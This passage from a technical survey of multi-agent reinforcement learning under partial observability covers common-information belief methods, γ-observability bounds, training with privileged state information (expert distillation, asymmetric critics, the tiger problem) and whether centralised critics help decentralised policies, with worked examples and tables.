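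π′ = F(π, γ₁, γ₂, z).

Nayyar and colleagues require that this formula not depend on the prescriptions, so that π′ = F(π, z). Any two joint policies that could have produced the same common information must then give the same belief.

Without this condition, a player could gain by misleading the others. The coordinators don't see each other's prescriptions, so if the second secretly changes its prescription, the first keeps updating its belief as if nothing had happened. The second can then track both the true belief and its opponent's mistaken one, and exploit the difference. Its best response depends on both beliefs, so a single belief no longer summarises the position adequately. A team doesn't have this problem, because its members share a goal and have no reason to depart secretly from the best joint plan.

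Poker doesn't meet the condition, because a bet is common information but the player's card stays private, and what the bet implies about the card depends on how often the player bluffs. The condition holds if the players reveal all their observations and actions one stage later. With a longer delay it generally fails, because a player's last action is still private when the next one is due, and the others can only guess it from the player's policy. The condition can still hold with longer delays in some games, for example when no player's actions affect the state.

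### One stage worked through

Nayyar and colleagues illustrate the method with a two-stage game. The state is 0 or 1, with equal probability at the start. Player 1 sees the state, while player 2 has a sensor that is right two thirds of the time. In each stage, both players choose 0 or 1 at the same time, then tell each other everything they saw and did. Each wants to keep its own total cost low.

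| Actions of players 1 and 2 | Their costs in state 0 | Their costs in state 1 | Chance that state 0 leads to state 1 | Chance that state 1 leads to state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

At the second stage, both players know the first state and both first actions, so they can look up the probability that the state is now 1 in the table. This probability doesn't depend on why they chose those actions. It can only be 0.75, 0.6 or 0.5, and the same would be true at every later stage of a longer game.

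In the second stage, both players choosing 1 whatever they see is an equilibrium. Player 2's cost is 0 if it chooses 1 and would be 1 if it chose 0. Player 1's cost is 1 if the state is 1 and 0 if the state is 0, whichever action it takes, so its expected cost is 0.75, 0.6 or 0.5. Player 2's expected cost is 0.

Now add these future costs to the costs of the first stage. Suppose player 2's prescription is to choose the opposite of what its sensor shows. If the state is 0, player 2 chooses 1 with probability 2/3. Player 1's expected total cost is then

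⅔ × 0.75 + ⅓ × 0.6 = 0.70 for choosing 1,

⅔ × 0.6 + ⅓ × 1.75 = 0.98 for choosing 0.

If the state is 1, the same calculation gives a cost of 0.90 for choosing 1 and 0.87 for choosing 0, so player 1 should again choose the opposite of what it sees. This is only because of the second stage, since the first-stage costs alone would leave player 1 indifferent. Player 2's expected cost is 1/3 if it chooses the opposite of its sensor reading and 2/3 if it copies it. Neither player can gain by changing, so this pair of prescriptions completes an equilibrium of the whole game.

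Some one-stage games have no deterministic equilibrium, but if prescriptions can randomise, the method always finds an equilibrium of a finite game. It may miss other equilibria, in which players respond to details of the past that the belief leaves out. Missing them doesn't matter in a two-player zero-sum game, where all equilibria have the same value. *Common Information based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (2014) applies the method to games with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. Under the paper's assumptions, such a game has exactly one equilibrium of the kind that the method finds, although it may have other Nash equilibria.

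Working backwards saves a lot of computation. The number of policies grows doubly exponentially with the number of stages, while the number of one-stage games to solve is at most the number of possible common histories. But the number of histories still grows exponentially, and few games have only three possible beliefs.

### Why the observations must also be informative

Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, asked what it would take to avoid this exponential growth. Their answer combines information sharing with a condition on the observations, which they call γ-observability. Let b and b′ be any two distributions over the hidden state, and let Ob and Ob′ be the distributions of joint observations that they produce. A game is γ-observable if, at every stage,

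‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. Here γ plays the part that α plays in the weakly revealing condition, although the two conditions measure differences in different ways. A coin sensor that is right 75% of the time gives γ = 0.5, and one that is right 55% of the time gives γ = 0.1.

Liu and Zhang prove that neither requirement is enough on its own. Both proofs start from a PSPACE-hard problem in which a single player faces a hidden state, and add a second player who has only one possible action.

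- **Sharing without informative observations.** The dummy sees nothing, and the players share everything. The real player learns nothing from the dummy, so its problem is exactly as hard as before.
- **Informative observations without sharing.** The dummy sees the true state, which makes the game γ-observable with γ = 1, the highest possible value. But the dummy can't tell the real player what it sees, so again the problem is as hard as before.

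The dummy's reward can equal the real player's or be its negative, so the result covers both cooperative and zero-sum games. It also covers approximate equilibria, including correlated and coarse correlated ones.

### Forgetting the distant past

With both requirements in place, the players can ignore most of their common history, because later observations gradually correct a wrong belief about the distant past. Suppose a coin lies heads up and a sensor reads it correctly 75% of the time. One player starts out 90% sure of heads, and another thinks heads and tails are equally likely. Each report of heads multiplies both players' odds on heads by 3, and each report of tails divides them by 3. After eight reports, six of them correct, the first player is 99.9% sure of heads and the second 98.8%, so the gap between them has shrunk from 40 percentage points to about one. If the sensor were right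 only 55% of the time, narrowing the gap this much would take about 220 reports.

Liu and Zhang therefore keep only the last L stages of the common information. For each possible recent history, they compute a belief as if every state had been equally likely L stages ago. They then work backwards, solving a one-stage game between prescriptions for each recent history. The proof requires L to be at least proportional to γ⁻⁴ log(S/ε′), where S is the number of states and ε′ is the error allowed in the belief. Belief errors add up over a game of H stages, so ε′ has to be roughly H² times smaller than the error allowed in the equilibrium. The required L stays manageable because it grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε′.

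The belief only has to be accurate on average. It may be badly wrong after some unlikely histories, but these occur too rarely to matter much. Keeping it accurate after every history could require an exponentially large memory, even in a γ-observable game.

The one-stage games could also be too large, since a player with two actions and 20 possible pieces of private information has more than a million deterministic prescriptions. But a player's expected reward is linear in its own action probabilities, so 40 numbers can describe a randomised prescription. Behaviour policies offer the same reduction in size over lists of complete plans.

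All of this assumes that the trainer knows the rules. When it doesn't, Liu and Zhang's algorithm learns an approximate model from play:

1. Find policies that explore widely enough to visit the reachable states often.
2. Play many games with them. For each recent common history, estimate how likely each combination of private information is, and what the players will observe next after each joint action.
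3. Combine these estimates into a model of the game and work backwards through it.
4. Repeat this with several sets of exploring policies, and keep the joint policy from which the players gain least by deviating in test games.

Estimating the private information separately in step 2 means that the trainer doesn't have to try every prescription, which would take exponentially many games. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium, and both the computing time and the number of games are at most

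(AO)^(Cγ⁻⁴ log(SHO/γε)) × log(1/δ),

where A and O are the numbers of joint actions and joint observations, and C is a constant that Liu and Zhang don't specify. The bound is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the size of the problem. Doubling the number of stages adds a fixed amount to the exponent, whereas it roughly squares the number of complete histories.

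The factor γ⁻⁴ is the weak point, rising from 16 when γ = 0.5 to 10,000 when γ = 0.1. The table shows the exponent for a small game with 10 states, 100 stages, four joint actions, four joint observations and ε = 0.1, assuming, generously, that C = 1 and the logarithm is natural.

| γ | Accuracy of a coin sensor with this γ | γ⁻⁴ | Exponent of AO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95% | 1.5 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 16 | 181 |
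| 0.2 | 60% | 625 | 7,600 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 10,000 | 129,000 |

The same game has about 16⁹⁹ complete histories before its last stage, so for all but the best sensor, the bound is larger than the number of histories it was meant to avoid. The game would need about 190 stages for the bound to be smaller than the number of histories when γ = 0.5, and about 205,000 stages when γ = 0.1. The algorithm may do much better than its bound in practice. Still, the theorem is useful mainly for showing which features make a game hard, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone can solve a particular game.

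The bound also grows exponentially with the number of players, because each new player multiplies A and O. Liu and Zhang leave open how to avoid this growth and how to do without the central trainer.

### Equilibria are easier than the best team policy

The algorithm finds an ε-Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and in cooperative games. In general-sum games it finds only an approximate correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium, because finding a Nash equilibrium can be intractable even when the game has one stage.

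A Nash equilibrium may be a poor result for a team. For example, if two teammates need to choose the same action, it is an equilibrium for each to choose by coin toss. Their expected reward is linear in each player's probabilities when the other's are fixed, but over both players' probabilities together it has two peaks, one for each action they could agree on. With many private signals, there can be a huge number of peaks.

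Liu and Zhang prove that finding the best pair of prescriptions is NP-hard, even for two players in a single stage with γ = 1. Sharing everything one stage late doesn't help, because a one-stage game ends before anything is shared. The difficulty goes away if the problem splits into a separate part for each player, or if the players' private information is nested, so that each player knows everything that the players before it know. In the nested case, a computer can optimise over the players one at a time, as if they were successive stages of a single-player problem.

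The table lists the sharing patterns for which Liu and Zhang prove a quasi-polynomial bound, assuming γ-observability. All of them allow an equilibrium to be computed, and the last column gives any further condition needed to find a team's best policies.

| What the players share | What is private when they act | Further condition for the best team policies |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, at once | Nothing | None |
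| Everything, one stage late | Each player's latest observation | State changes, observations and rewards separate into a part for each player |
| All past actions; player 1's observations at once and player 2's one stage late | Player 2's latest observation | None |
| Player 1's observations and actions at once and player 2's observations d stages late, where only player 1 affects the state | Player 2's last d observations | The reward is a sum of terms that each depend on one player's action |
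| All observations, d stages late, where nobody affects the state | Each player's last d observations | The same |

### Other summaries of the past

Altabaa and Yang (2024), in *On the Role of Information Structure in Reinforcement Learning*, describe who knows what in a more general way, by drawing a game as a graph with an arrow from each event to the later events it directly affects. They then look for the smallest set of variables, hidden or visible, that separates past observations from future ones. Once the values of these variables are known, past observations don't help predict future ones. In an ordinary partially observable stochastic game, the set contains only the hidden state. If each new state depended on the previous two states, the set would contain both, and S states would give S² combinations.

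The number of combinations largely determines how many times Altabaa and Yang's algorithm must play a game to find a team's best policy or an equilibrium. The analysis can therefore identify learnable games that don't fit the usual models. But it measures only the number of plays, not the computation required, and Liu and Zhang point out that the algorithm relies on intractable computations.

*Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Yang and Doan, 2026) takes a more practical approach. In a potential game, whenever one player alone changes its policy, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's expected reward. Common-reward games are the simplest case, since the potential is the reward itself. Policy gradients are less likely to cycle in potential games than in matching pennies, because all the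 players are in effect trying to increase the same function.

Yang and Doan give each player a fixed rule for compressing the past into a limited number of internal states, one for the shared information and another for its private memory. All the players then update at once by natural policy gradient. Call the most that any player could gain by deviating the Nash gap. Averaged over T updates, it is at most

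a term proportional to √(n/(aT)), plus an error that comes from the compression,

where n is the number of players and a is the lowest total probability that any player gives to its best actions in any situation. Quadrupling the number of updates halves the first term. The second term depends on how far the belief based on the compressed information can be from the belief based on all the common information, and further training doesn't reduce it.

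The second term can be very large. Suppose there are two players, the discount factor is 0.9, the potential is between 0 and 1 at each stage, a = 0.5, and every situation has at least a 10% chance of coming up. The Nash gap can't exceed 10 in this game, and the bound is less than 10 only if the error in the belief is below about 0.0001. The theorem also assumes that the players know exactly how much better each action is than their average.

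Yang and Doan's simulations replace these exact values with neural networks. In two small common-reward games, players who remembered the last two stages earned more than players who reacted only to the latest observation. In one game, where two nodes have to take turns on a communication channel, the players without memory failed to learn at all. Each player's memory included its teammate's past observations, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from remembering and how much from sharing.

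### Sharing in training is not sharing in play

Liu and Zhang describe centralised training as a common form of information sharing. The comparison is reasonable, but their theorems use policies that take the common information as an input, so the players must have it while they play. Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) doesn't assume this. For example, a robot whose policy needs its teammates' recent observations can't use that policy when the radio is off.

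The proof with the dummy player shows that the difference between sharing information during training and sharing it during play matters. The dummy sees the true state, and a central trainer could read its observations throughout training. Even if the trainer also knows all the rules, finding a good policy for the other player is still PSPACE-hard, because that player won't have the dummy's observations when it acts. If the players have no common information during play, each of the coordinator's prescriptions has to cover a player's entire history, and the coordinator method saves nothing.

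Sharing information during play also changes the game, as when the guesser in matching pennies can see the coin. Teammates may share willingly, but opponents won't, so in a competitive game the common information has to come from the rules. Many games provide some, such as the bets in poker. The method then needs no extra communication, and a central trainer can compute policies that the players carry out separately. But poker doesn't meet the condition on beliefs, so poker programs compute beliefs from the policies they assume both players are following.

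Liu and Zhang tested the value of sharing information during play in three small cooperative tasks. They trained one method with a central critic and one without, and varied how soon players received each other's information, from immediately to never. Shorter delays generally led to faster learning and higher final rewards with both methods, except for the central-critic method on one task. The critic was central at every delay, so these gains can't have come from centralised training.

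They also tested their own learning algorithm on two standard cooperative problems lasting three to seven stages. It scored higher than two earlier common-information methods in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was the shortest version of a box-pushing task, where one earlier method scored 64.2 against 62.8.

Pooling the players' information only during training can still reduce the number of games needed for training. The optimistic algorithm of Liu, Szepesvári and Jin achieves this, but it requires an enormous amount of computation. Altabaa and Yang's framework specifies separately what each player can observe when it acts and what the learning algorithm can observe during training.

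## What is gained when the trainer can see the hidden state?

A simulator has to track the true state to run a game, so the trainer can usually record it even though no player will see it during play. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two common ways of using this privileged information. The trainer can train a policy that sees the state and then have another policy copy it, or it can train a critic that sees the state and use its ratings to improve a policy that doesn't. Both methods are easiest to follow with a single player, because no opponent is adapting at the same time.

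### Copying an expert that sees the state

In expert distillation, the trainer first trains an expert policy that takes the true state as input. Nothing is hidden from the expert, so standard methods can train it quickly. A student policy, which receives only the history of observations, then learns to reproduce the expert's actions. The student can't act differently in two states that look the same to it. With the usual measure of error, it learns to play a mixture of the expert's actions, weighted by its belief about the state.

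The tiger problem shows how copying an expert that sees the hidden state can go wrong. A tiger is behind one of two doors, with equal probability, and treasure is behind the other. The player gains 10 points for opening the treasure door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. The player can also listen before choosing, which loses 1 point. An expert that sees the tiger opens the treasure door at once and never listens. To a student that can't see the tiger, the expert seems to choose a door at random, and copying it earns ½ × 10 − ½ × 100 = −45 points on average. If listening always reveals where the tiger is, a player who listens once and then opens the treasure door earns 10 − 1 = 9. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) makes the same comparison with discounted rewards.

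Listening is usually less reliable than that. In the version that *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2020) describes, the sound comes from the wrong door 15% of the time. Opening a door after one report would earn 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, before subtracting the penalty for listening. The best policy is to keep listening until one door has three more reports than the other, which earns about 5.2 on average.

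More training data doesn't help the student. Even if the trainer made the student listen and then showed it what the expert would do, it would learn which door to open after a report, but not to listen. Vuorio and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to pick fruit by imitating people who judge ripeness by touch. The robot has no sense of touch, so when it is unsure about a fruit it should turn it round and look at the other side, but the people never demonstrate this.

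Copying can also fail when there is no information to gather. If the player can walk away for a reward of 0 but can't listen, the expert still always opens a door, and the student still loses 45 on average. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) gives another variant of the tiger problem in which copying fails without any need for exploration. Cai and colleagues prove that copying can fail even when observations are fairly informative. For any γ below 1, where γ measures how informative the observations are, they construct a problem with one stage, two states, two observations and two actions. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best copy of the expert falls short of the best policy by almost (1 − γ)/4, however much data the student has. For a sensor that is right 75% of the time, γ is 0.5 and the shortfall is about 0.125.

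The same mistake affects some planning methods that don't learn. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) points out that planners built on solutions to the fully visible problem never listen for the tiger either. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) reports a related problem when a language model copies a teacher that has seen the answer.

### When copying works

Copying works if the student can always work out the current state with certainty from its whole history. Cai and colleagues call this the deterministic filter condition. The first observation must determine the first state, and after that the previous state, the last action and the new observation must together determine the new state. The tiger problem fails the condition because the player does not know at the start where the tiger is.

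The condition holds in games where each observation can occur in only one state, and in games where the last k observations and actions identify the state, even if k is large and unknown. It also holds if the first state is fixed and transitions are deterministic, since the player can then work out the state from its own actions alone.

The lock with two buttons and a sequence of 30 presses is a game of this last kind. A learner that sees nothing until the lock opens may have to try about a billion sequences. If the trainer can see the hidden state, which records whether the presses so far are correct, each failed attempt reveals at least one more correct press, so the trainer needs at most 31 attempts. The finished policy makes the 30 presses in order without needing to see the state.

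Cai and colleagues' algorithm trains an expert by any standard method and plays games with it to collect records of the previous state, action, observation and new state. From these it builds a decoder, a table that gives the new state for each combination of the other three. During play, the student applies the decoder after every observation and takes the action the expert would take in the decoded state. If the decoder makes a mistake in at most a fraction ε of games, the student earns at most Hε less than the expert, where H is the number of stages and rewards are at most 1 per stage. The number of games and the computing time are polynomial. If the trainer cannot see the states, the number of games needed can grow exponentially with k.

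Real observations rarely identify the state perfectly. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the state of simulated walking robots from recent observations, and found errors that persisted, especially early in each run. They therefore studied a weaker condition, in which each observation identifies the state with probability at least 1 − δ and may otherwise be misleading.

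Under this condition, the result depends on whether chance affects the transitions. If it doesn't, evidence about the state accumulates. A student that remembers the last L observations then loses at most an amount proportional to δ, plus

2H√S (8δ)^(L/2),

where S is the number of states. For δ = 0.01, each extra observation in memory multiplies the second term by about 0.28, so a moderately long memory is enough.

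If chance affects the transitions, old observations may contain little information about the current state. In the extreme case, the game draws a new state at random in every stage. A student that misreads 1% of observations will then depart from the expert at least once in about 63% of 100-stage games, however much it remembers. But this result measures the distance from an expert that no policy without access to the state could match, so it doesn't prove that a student trained another way would earn a higher payoff.

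The experiments are more direct evidence. Song and colleagues compared copying an expert with reinforcement learning that never used the true state, on three simulated walking and running tasks. Without noise, copying reached the highest rewards on all three and took less time, provided the student generated its own experience and the expert supplied the correct actions for it. With random noise added to the motor commands, reinforcement learning did better at the higher noise levels. A longer memory sometimes helped reinforcement learning but didn't help copying.

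### Making the expert easier to copy

The best expert isn't always the best one to copy. Song and colleagues trained experts with different amounts of motor noise, then had students copy them in an environment where the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2. Some experts trained with noise above 0.2 produced better students than the expert trained at 0.2, by a wide margin for the humanoid robot and a small one for the robot dog. This is probably because noise encourages an expert to act similarly in similar states, so a student that confuses those states loses less. The benefit disappeared when the environment had no noise.

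*Suphx* (Li, Koyamada and colleagues, 2020) had already used a different way of moving from an expert to a student, to train a program for four-player Japanese Mahjong. Each player has up to 13 hidden tiles, and at a typical decision the hidden tiles could be arranged in more than 10⁴⁸ ways. Li and colleagues found that a student couldn't successfully copy an expert that saw all the tiles, because the expert's play was too far beyond the student's ability.

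They replaced simple copying with "oracle guiding", which turns the expert itself into the student:

1. Train a policy by reinforcement learning with every tile visible.
2. Continue training while randomly blanking out parts of the hidden information. Reduce the probability of keeping each part from 1 to 0.
3. Once the policy sees only what a player would see, train it further with a tenth of the earlier learning rate, and discard examples that the current policy would treat very differently from the policy that generated them.

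This policy keeps learning from its own rewards, unlike a student that copies a teacher. In the tiger problem, it could learn that listening increases its reward in the games where the tiger's position is blank.

Li and colleagues trained two versions of the program for 1.5 million games each, one with oracle guiding and one without. Across a million test games against weaker programs, the version with oracle guiding ranked higher. They estimated the uncertainty by resampling the test games, which doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs. The full program, Suphx, reached a long-term rank of 8.74 dan on the Tenhou platform, compared with 7.46 for a group of top human players, but it used other techniques too, including a predictor of the final game reward. These results measure playing strength against particular opponents and don't show how close the programs came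 to equilibrium.

### Averaging a critic over beliefs

A critic that sees the state can teach the student to listen for the tiger, even though an expert that sees the state never listens. Suppose the player has heard one report from the left door and will follow the three-report rule if it listens again. The table shows the value of each action from then on. The middle columns give the critic's values, and the last column averages them using the player's belief that the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85.

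| Action | Value if the tiger is on the left | Value if the tiger is on the right | Average over the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the right door | 10 | −100 | −6.5 |
| Open the left door | −100 | 10 | −83.5 |
| Listen again | 7.0 | 1.1 | 6.2 |

Listening is never the best action for someone who can see the tiger, but it has the highest average payoff across the tiger's possible positions. Expert distillation keeps only the best action in each state, so it loses how bad the other actions would be.

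The standard algorithm, asymmetric actor-critic, averages the critic's values implicitly, by sampling many games. Under standard hardness assumptions, it needs more than a polynomial number of games on some γ-observable problems. This is because those problems need more than polynomial computation, and the algorithm's total computation is roughly proportional to the number of games played, since each update involves only the histories in the latest games.

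Cai and colleagues get round this by doing much more computation per game. They learn the beliefs first:

1. For each state and stage, train a policy that can see the state to reach that state as often as possible. Play games with it, try every action there, and count the observations and next states.
2. Remove the states that even these policies rarely reach, and redirect the probability of entering them to the remaining states. Estimates for rarely visited states would be unreliable, and could make the learned model much less observable than the real game.
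3. In the resulting model, use Bayes' rule to compute a belief for every possible memory, where a memory consists of the last L observations and actions.

They then improve the policy, which receives only the memory:

4. Estimate Q(z, s, a), the expected future reward for taking action a with memory z in state s. Add a bonus where there is little data, to encourage exploration.
5. Average over the states, using the belief b(s | z), to get q(z, a) = Σₛ b(s | z) Q(z, s, a).
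6. For every memory, multiply the probability of each action by exp(ηq(z, a)), where η is the step size, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6, and at the end choose one of the resulting policies at random.

Step 6 updates all the memories together, including those that didn't come up in the latest games. The policy is within about ε + H²ε_b of the best possible, where ε_b is the average error in the beliefs. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of games needed to learn the beliefs is

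(S²AH²O + S³AH²)/ε_b² + S⁴A²H⁶O/(ε_b γ²),

where A and O are the numbers of actions and observations. Improving the policy also takes a polynomial number of games. The computing time is still quasi-polynomial, because the number of memories grows as (AO)ᴸ and L has to be about γ⁻⁴ log(SH/ε). Cai and colleagues cite a proof that this can't be improved in general, even for a planner that knows the rules.

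In theory, access to the states greatly reduces the number of games needed. For the small game with ten states, 100 stages and a 75% sensor, Liu and Zhang's bound without access to the states was about 10²¹⁸ games. With access, the formula above gives about 3 × 10²³ games for learning the beliefs, and reducing the sensor's accuracy to 55% multiplies this by only 25. Even 10²³ games is far more than anyone could play. Cai and colleagues tested their algorithms only on random problems with two or three states and five or ten stages, where their versions of distillation and actor-critic generally beat the standard algorithms, though often by less than the spread between results.

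*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) explains why seeing the state can help an algorithm closer to the one people normally use. The player has a limited memory, so two histories that call for different beliefs may look the same to it. A critic with the same limited memory therefore makes errors that extra data doesn't remove. If the critic also sees the state, the terms for these errors disappear from the error bound. With either critic, the remaining term that depends on the number of updates, K, shrinks in proportion to K^(−1/4). The other remaining terms, including the error from approximating the values with a linear function, don't shrink with more updates.

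Both results are upper bounds, so they don't prove that either critic always learns faster. Another error term, for fitting the policy update, can also be larger when the critic sees the state. Lambrechts and colleagues assume that the policies keep visiting every situation the best policy would visit, so they leave out the exploration problem that Cai and colleagues address. Both papers assume that the trainer sees the exact state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) studies critics that see only some of the state's features.

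### Several players

Cai and colleagues extend both methods to games with several players. For distillation, the expert is an equilibrium of the version of the game in which every player sees the state. Each player needs its own decoder, which must stay accurate if another player deviates and leads the game into unfamiliar states. The trainer therefore trains each player in turn to reach every state while the others follow the equilibrium, and collects data from those games.

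This produces an ε-Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and an approximate correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium in general-sum games, using polynomial numbers of games and computing steps. The theorem assumes that every player can work out the state from the common information and its own private information, and that beliefs based on the common information don't depend on past policies. In practice, a player may still not know what the others are about to do, or details that don't affect the state, such as the others' exact observations, but nothing else can be hidden from it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover hidden matching pennies or poker.

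Cai and colleagues prove that finding even a coarse correlated equilibrium is PSPACE-hard in general if we assume only that the players can work out the state together, as they could in Kuhn poker by showing each other their cards.

The method based on beliefs and critics works even when the state remains uncertain. It learns a joint belief over the state and every player's private information, given the recent common information. It then works backwards. At each step, it uses this belief to average each player's privileged values and solves a one-stage game between prescriptions. It finds the same kinds of equilibrium as the distillation method, with a polynomial number of games and quasi-polynomial computing time.

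Seeing the true states reduces the number of games required, but it doesn't extend the method to poker, because the assumptions about observations, beliefs and information sharing are essentially the ones Liu and Zhang needed without access to the states. The bound still grows exponentially with the number of players, and the finished policies still need the common information during play.

### Learning the states after each game

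Sometimes the trainer learns the hidden state only after the game ends. A data centre, for example, must assign a job to a server before anyone knows how long the job will run. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) studies single-player problems of this kind. The player acts on its observations alone, and the trainer sees the whole sequence of states afterwards.

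Their algorithm counts how often each state leads to each observation and each next state. It adds a reward bonus for rarely visited states, computes the best policy for the resulting model, and plays one game with it. Up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms, the number of games needed to come within ε of the best policy is

(SOH⁵ + SAH⁴)/ε².

For the same small game, this is about 4 × 10¹³. The number doesn't depend on γ, so the guarantee holds even if the observations give no information about the state. *Sample-Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Multiple Observations In Hindsight* (2023) considers trainers that receive extra observations after each game instead of the states.

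Lee and colleagues also prove that some problems need a number of games proportional to SO/ε², even if the trainer sees each state immediately. In these problems, two states require different actions but produce only slightly different observations. The trainer has to learn which observations are evidence for which state, and it needs many examples of each, no matter when it sees the states. In the worst case, seeing the states during the game does little to reduce the number of games.

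Seeing the hidden state can reduce the computation. Before every game, the hindsight algorithm has to find the best policy for a problem with a hidden state, which is PSPACE-hard in general. Even if the real game is γ-observable, the model learned from the first few games may not be. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem by exploring with policies that see the state, which are easy to compute, and by removing poorly explored states from the model.

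Access to the true states can't make the general planning problem easy, however, because the hardness results hold even when the trainer knows all the rules. The table compares the results with and without this access.

| Type of game | Games needed without the states | Games needed with the states | Computing time with the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player, who can identify the state from the last k observations and actions | Can be exponential in k | Polynomial | Polynomial |
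| One player, γ-observable | Quasi-polynomial | Polynomial | Quasi-polynomial |
| Several players, γ-observable, with suitable information sharing | Quasi-polynomial | Polynomial | Quasi-polynomial |
| One player, no special conditions | Can be exponential in H | Polynomial | PSPACE-hard |

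## Do centralised critics improve decentralised policies?

The main extra information that a trainer can give the critic in a single-player game is the hidden state, but with several players it can also include what the other players have observed and done. Nearly all policy-gradient methods that use centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) give the critic this information about other players, and for several years researchers mostly assumed that it helped.

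### One critic for everyone's histories

Write **h** for the list of all the players' histories and **a** for their joint action. A centralised critic estimates Q(**h**, **a**), the expected future reward given all of this information. The trainer uses it in the usual policy gradient, so player i's policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) changes in the direction

gᵢ = E[ Q(**h**, **a**) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ],

where the policy still sees only player i's own history, hᵢ. The alternative is a local critic, Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), which sees only what player i sees.

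Two methods made centralised critics popular. MADDPG, which Lowe and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives each player its own centralised critic, so it also works when the players' rewards differ. COMA, which Foerster and colleagues developed at about the same time, trains a team with one shared critic. To judge a player's action, COMA takes the action's value and subtracts the average value of all the actions that player could have taken, keeping its teammates' actions fixed. MAPPO, which Yu and colleagues described in 2022, adds a centralised critic to proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

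Later papers credited centralised critics with better cooperation, more stable training and less noisy updates. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) says that nobody had proved these benefits or compared state-of-the-art methods that used centralised critics with versions that used local critics.

### The same average, with more noise

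Suppose two teammates share a reward. The first sees a coin land, and the second has to call it without seeing it. A correct call earns the team 1 and a wrong call loses 1. The first teammate's two possible histories, "saw heads" and "saw tails", are equally likely.

When the caller says heads, a centralised critic gives the call a value of +1 if the teammate saw heads and −1 if the teammate saw tails. These values average 0 and have a variance of 1. A local critic gives both cases the same value, which is 0 once the critic is accurate. If the caller starts with an even mix of heads and tails, the local critic doesn't change the policy, while the centralised critic pushes it towards heads in some games and towards tails in others. Averaging over 100 games reduces the standard deviation of the value from 1 to 0.1, but the policy still drifts at random.

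Lyu and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. An accurate local critic is the average of the centralised one over everything player i can't see:

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ Q(**h**, **a**) | hᵢ, aᵢ ].

The term ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) depends only on player i's history and action, so it stays the same while the other histories vary. Averaging the centralised critic's updates therefore gives exactly the local critic's update. The variance can only be larger with the centralised critic, and the extra variance is proportional to the average of

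Var[ Q(**h**, **a**) | hᵢ, aᵢ ] × ‖∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ)‖².

Part of this comes from the other players' histories, as in the coin example, and part from their random choices of action.

A centralised critic makes the policy's updates noisier, but it is usually easier to train than a local one. The theorems leave out this advantage because they assume that both critics are already accurate. In another of the paper's examples, one player chooses cereal or pickles for breakfast and the other chooses milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. A centralised critic learns after a few games that cereal is worth 3 with milk and 0 with vodka, and these values never change. A local critic has to estimate cereal's average value, which is 1.5 if the teammate mixes evenly, from rewards that jump between 3 and 0. That average changes whenever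 the teammate's policy does, so the local critic is often out of date.

### Why the critic doesn't teach cooperation

Since the average updates are the same, a centralised critic gives a team no systematic help in finding a better equilibrium. The Climb Game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998, is a one-move game with a common reward:

| | Player 1 chooses A | Player 1 chooses B | Player 1 chooses C |
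|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 chooses A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Player 2 chooses B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Player 2 chooses C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If both players start by choosing at random, player 1 earns −6.3 on average from A, −7.7 from B and 3.7 from C, so training with either kind of critic pushes it towards C. The centralised critic quickly learns that the payoff is 11 when both players choose A. But player 1 can't choose player 2's action, so its update for A averages that 11 with the −30 and 0 it gets when player 2 chooses something else. If player 2 splits its other choices evenly between B and C, A is better than C for player 1 only when player 2 chooses A more than 65% of the time.

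Lyu and colleagues ran each method 50 times. With either critic, the players settled on C and C, for a reward of 5, while a single controller choosing both actions found the reward of 11. C and C isn't even an equilibrium, since player 2 could earn 6 by switching to B. The policies had probably become too close to deterministic to keep exploring.

### Critics that see only the state

Many centralised critics, including those in COMA and MADDPG, take the true state as input instead of the histories. The state is usually much shorter than a list of histories, so it is easier to learn from. However, *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) proves that a critic that is given only the state can produce the wrong update even on average.

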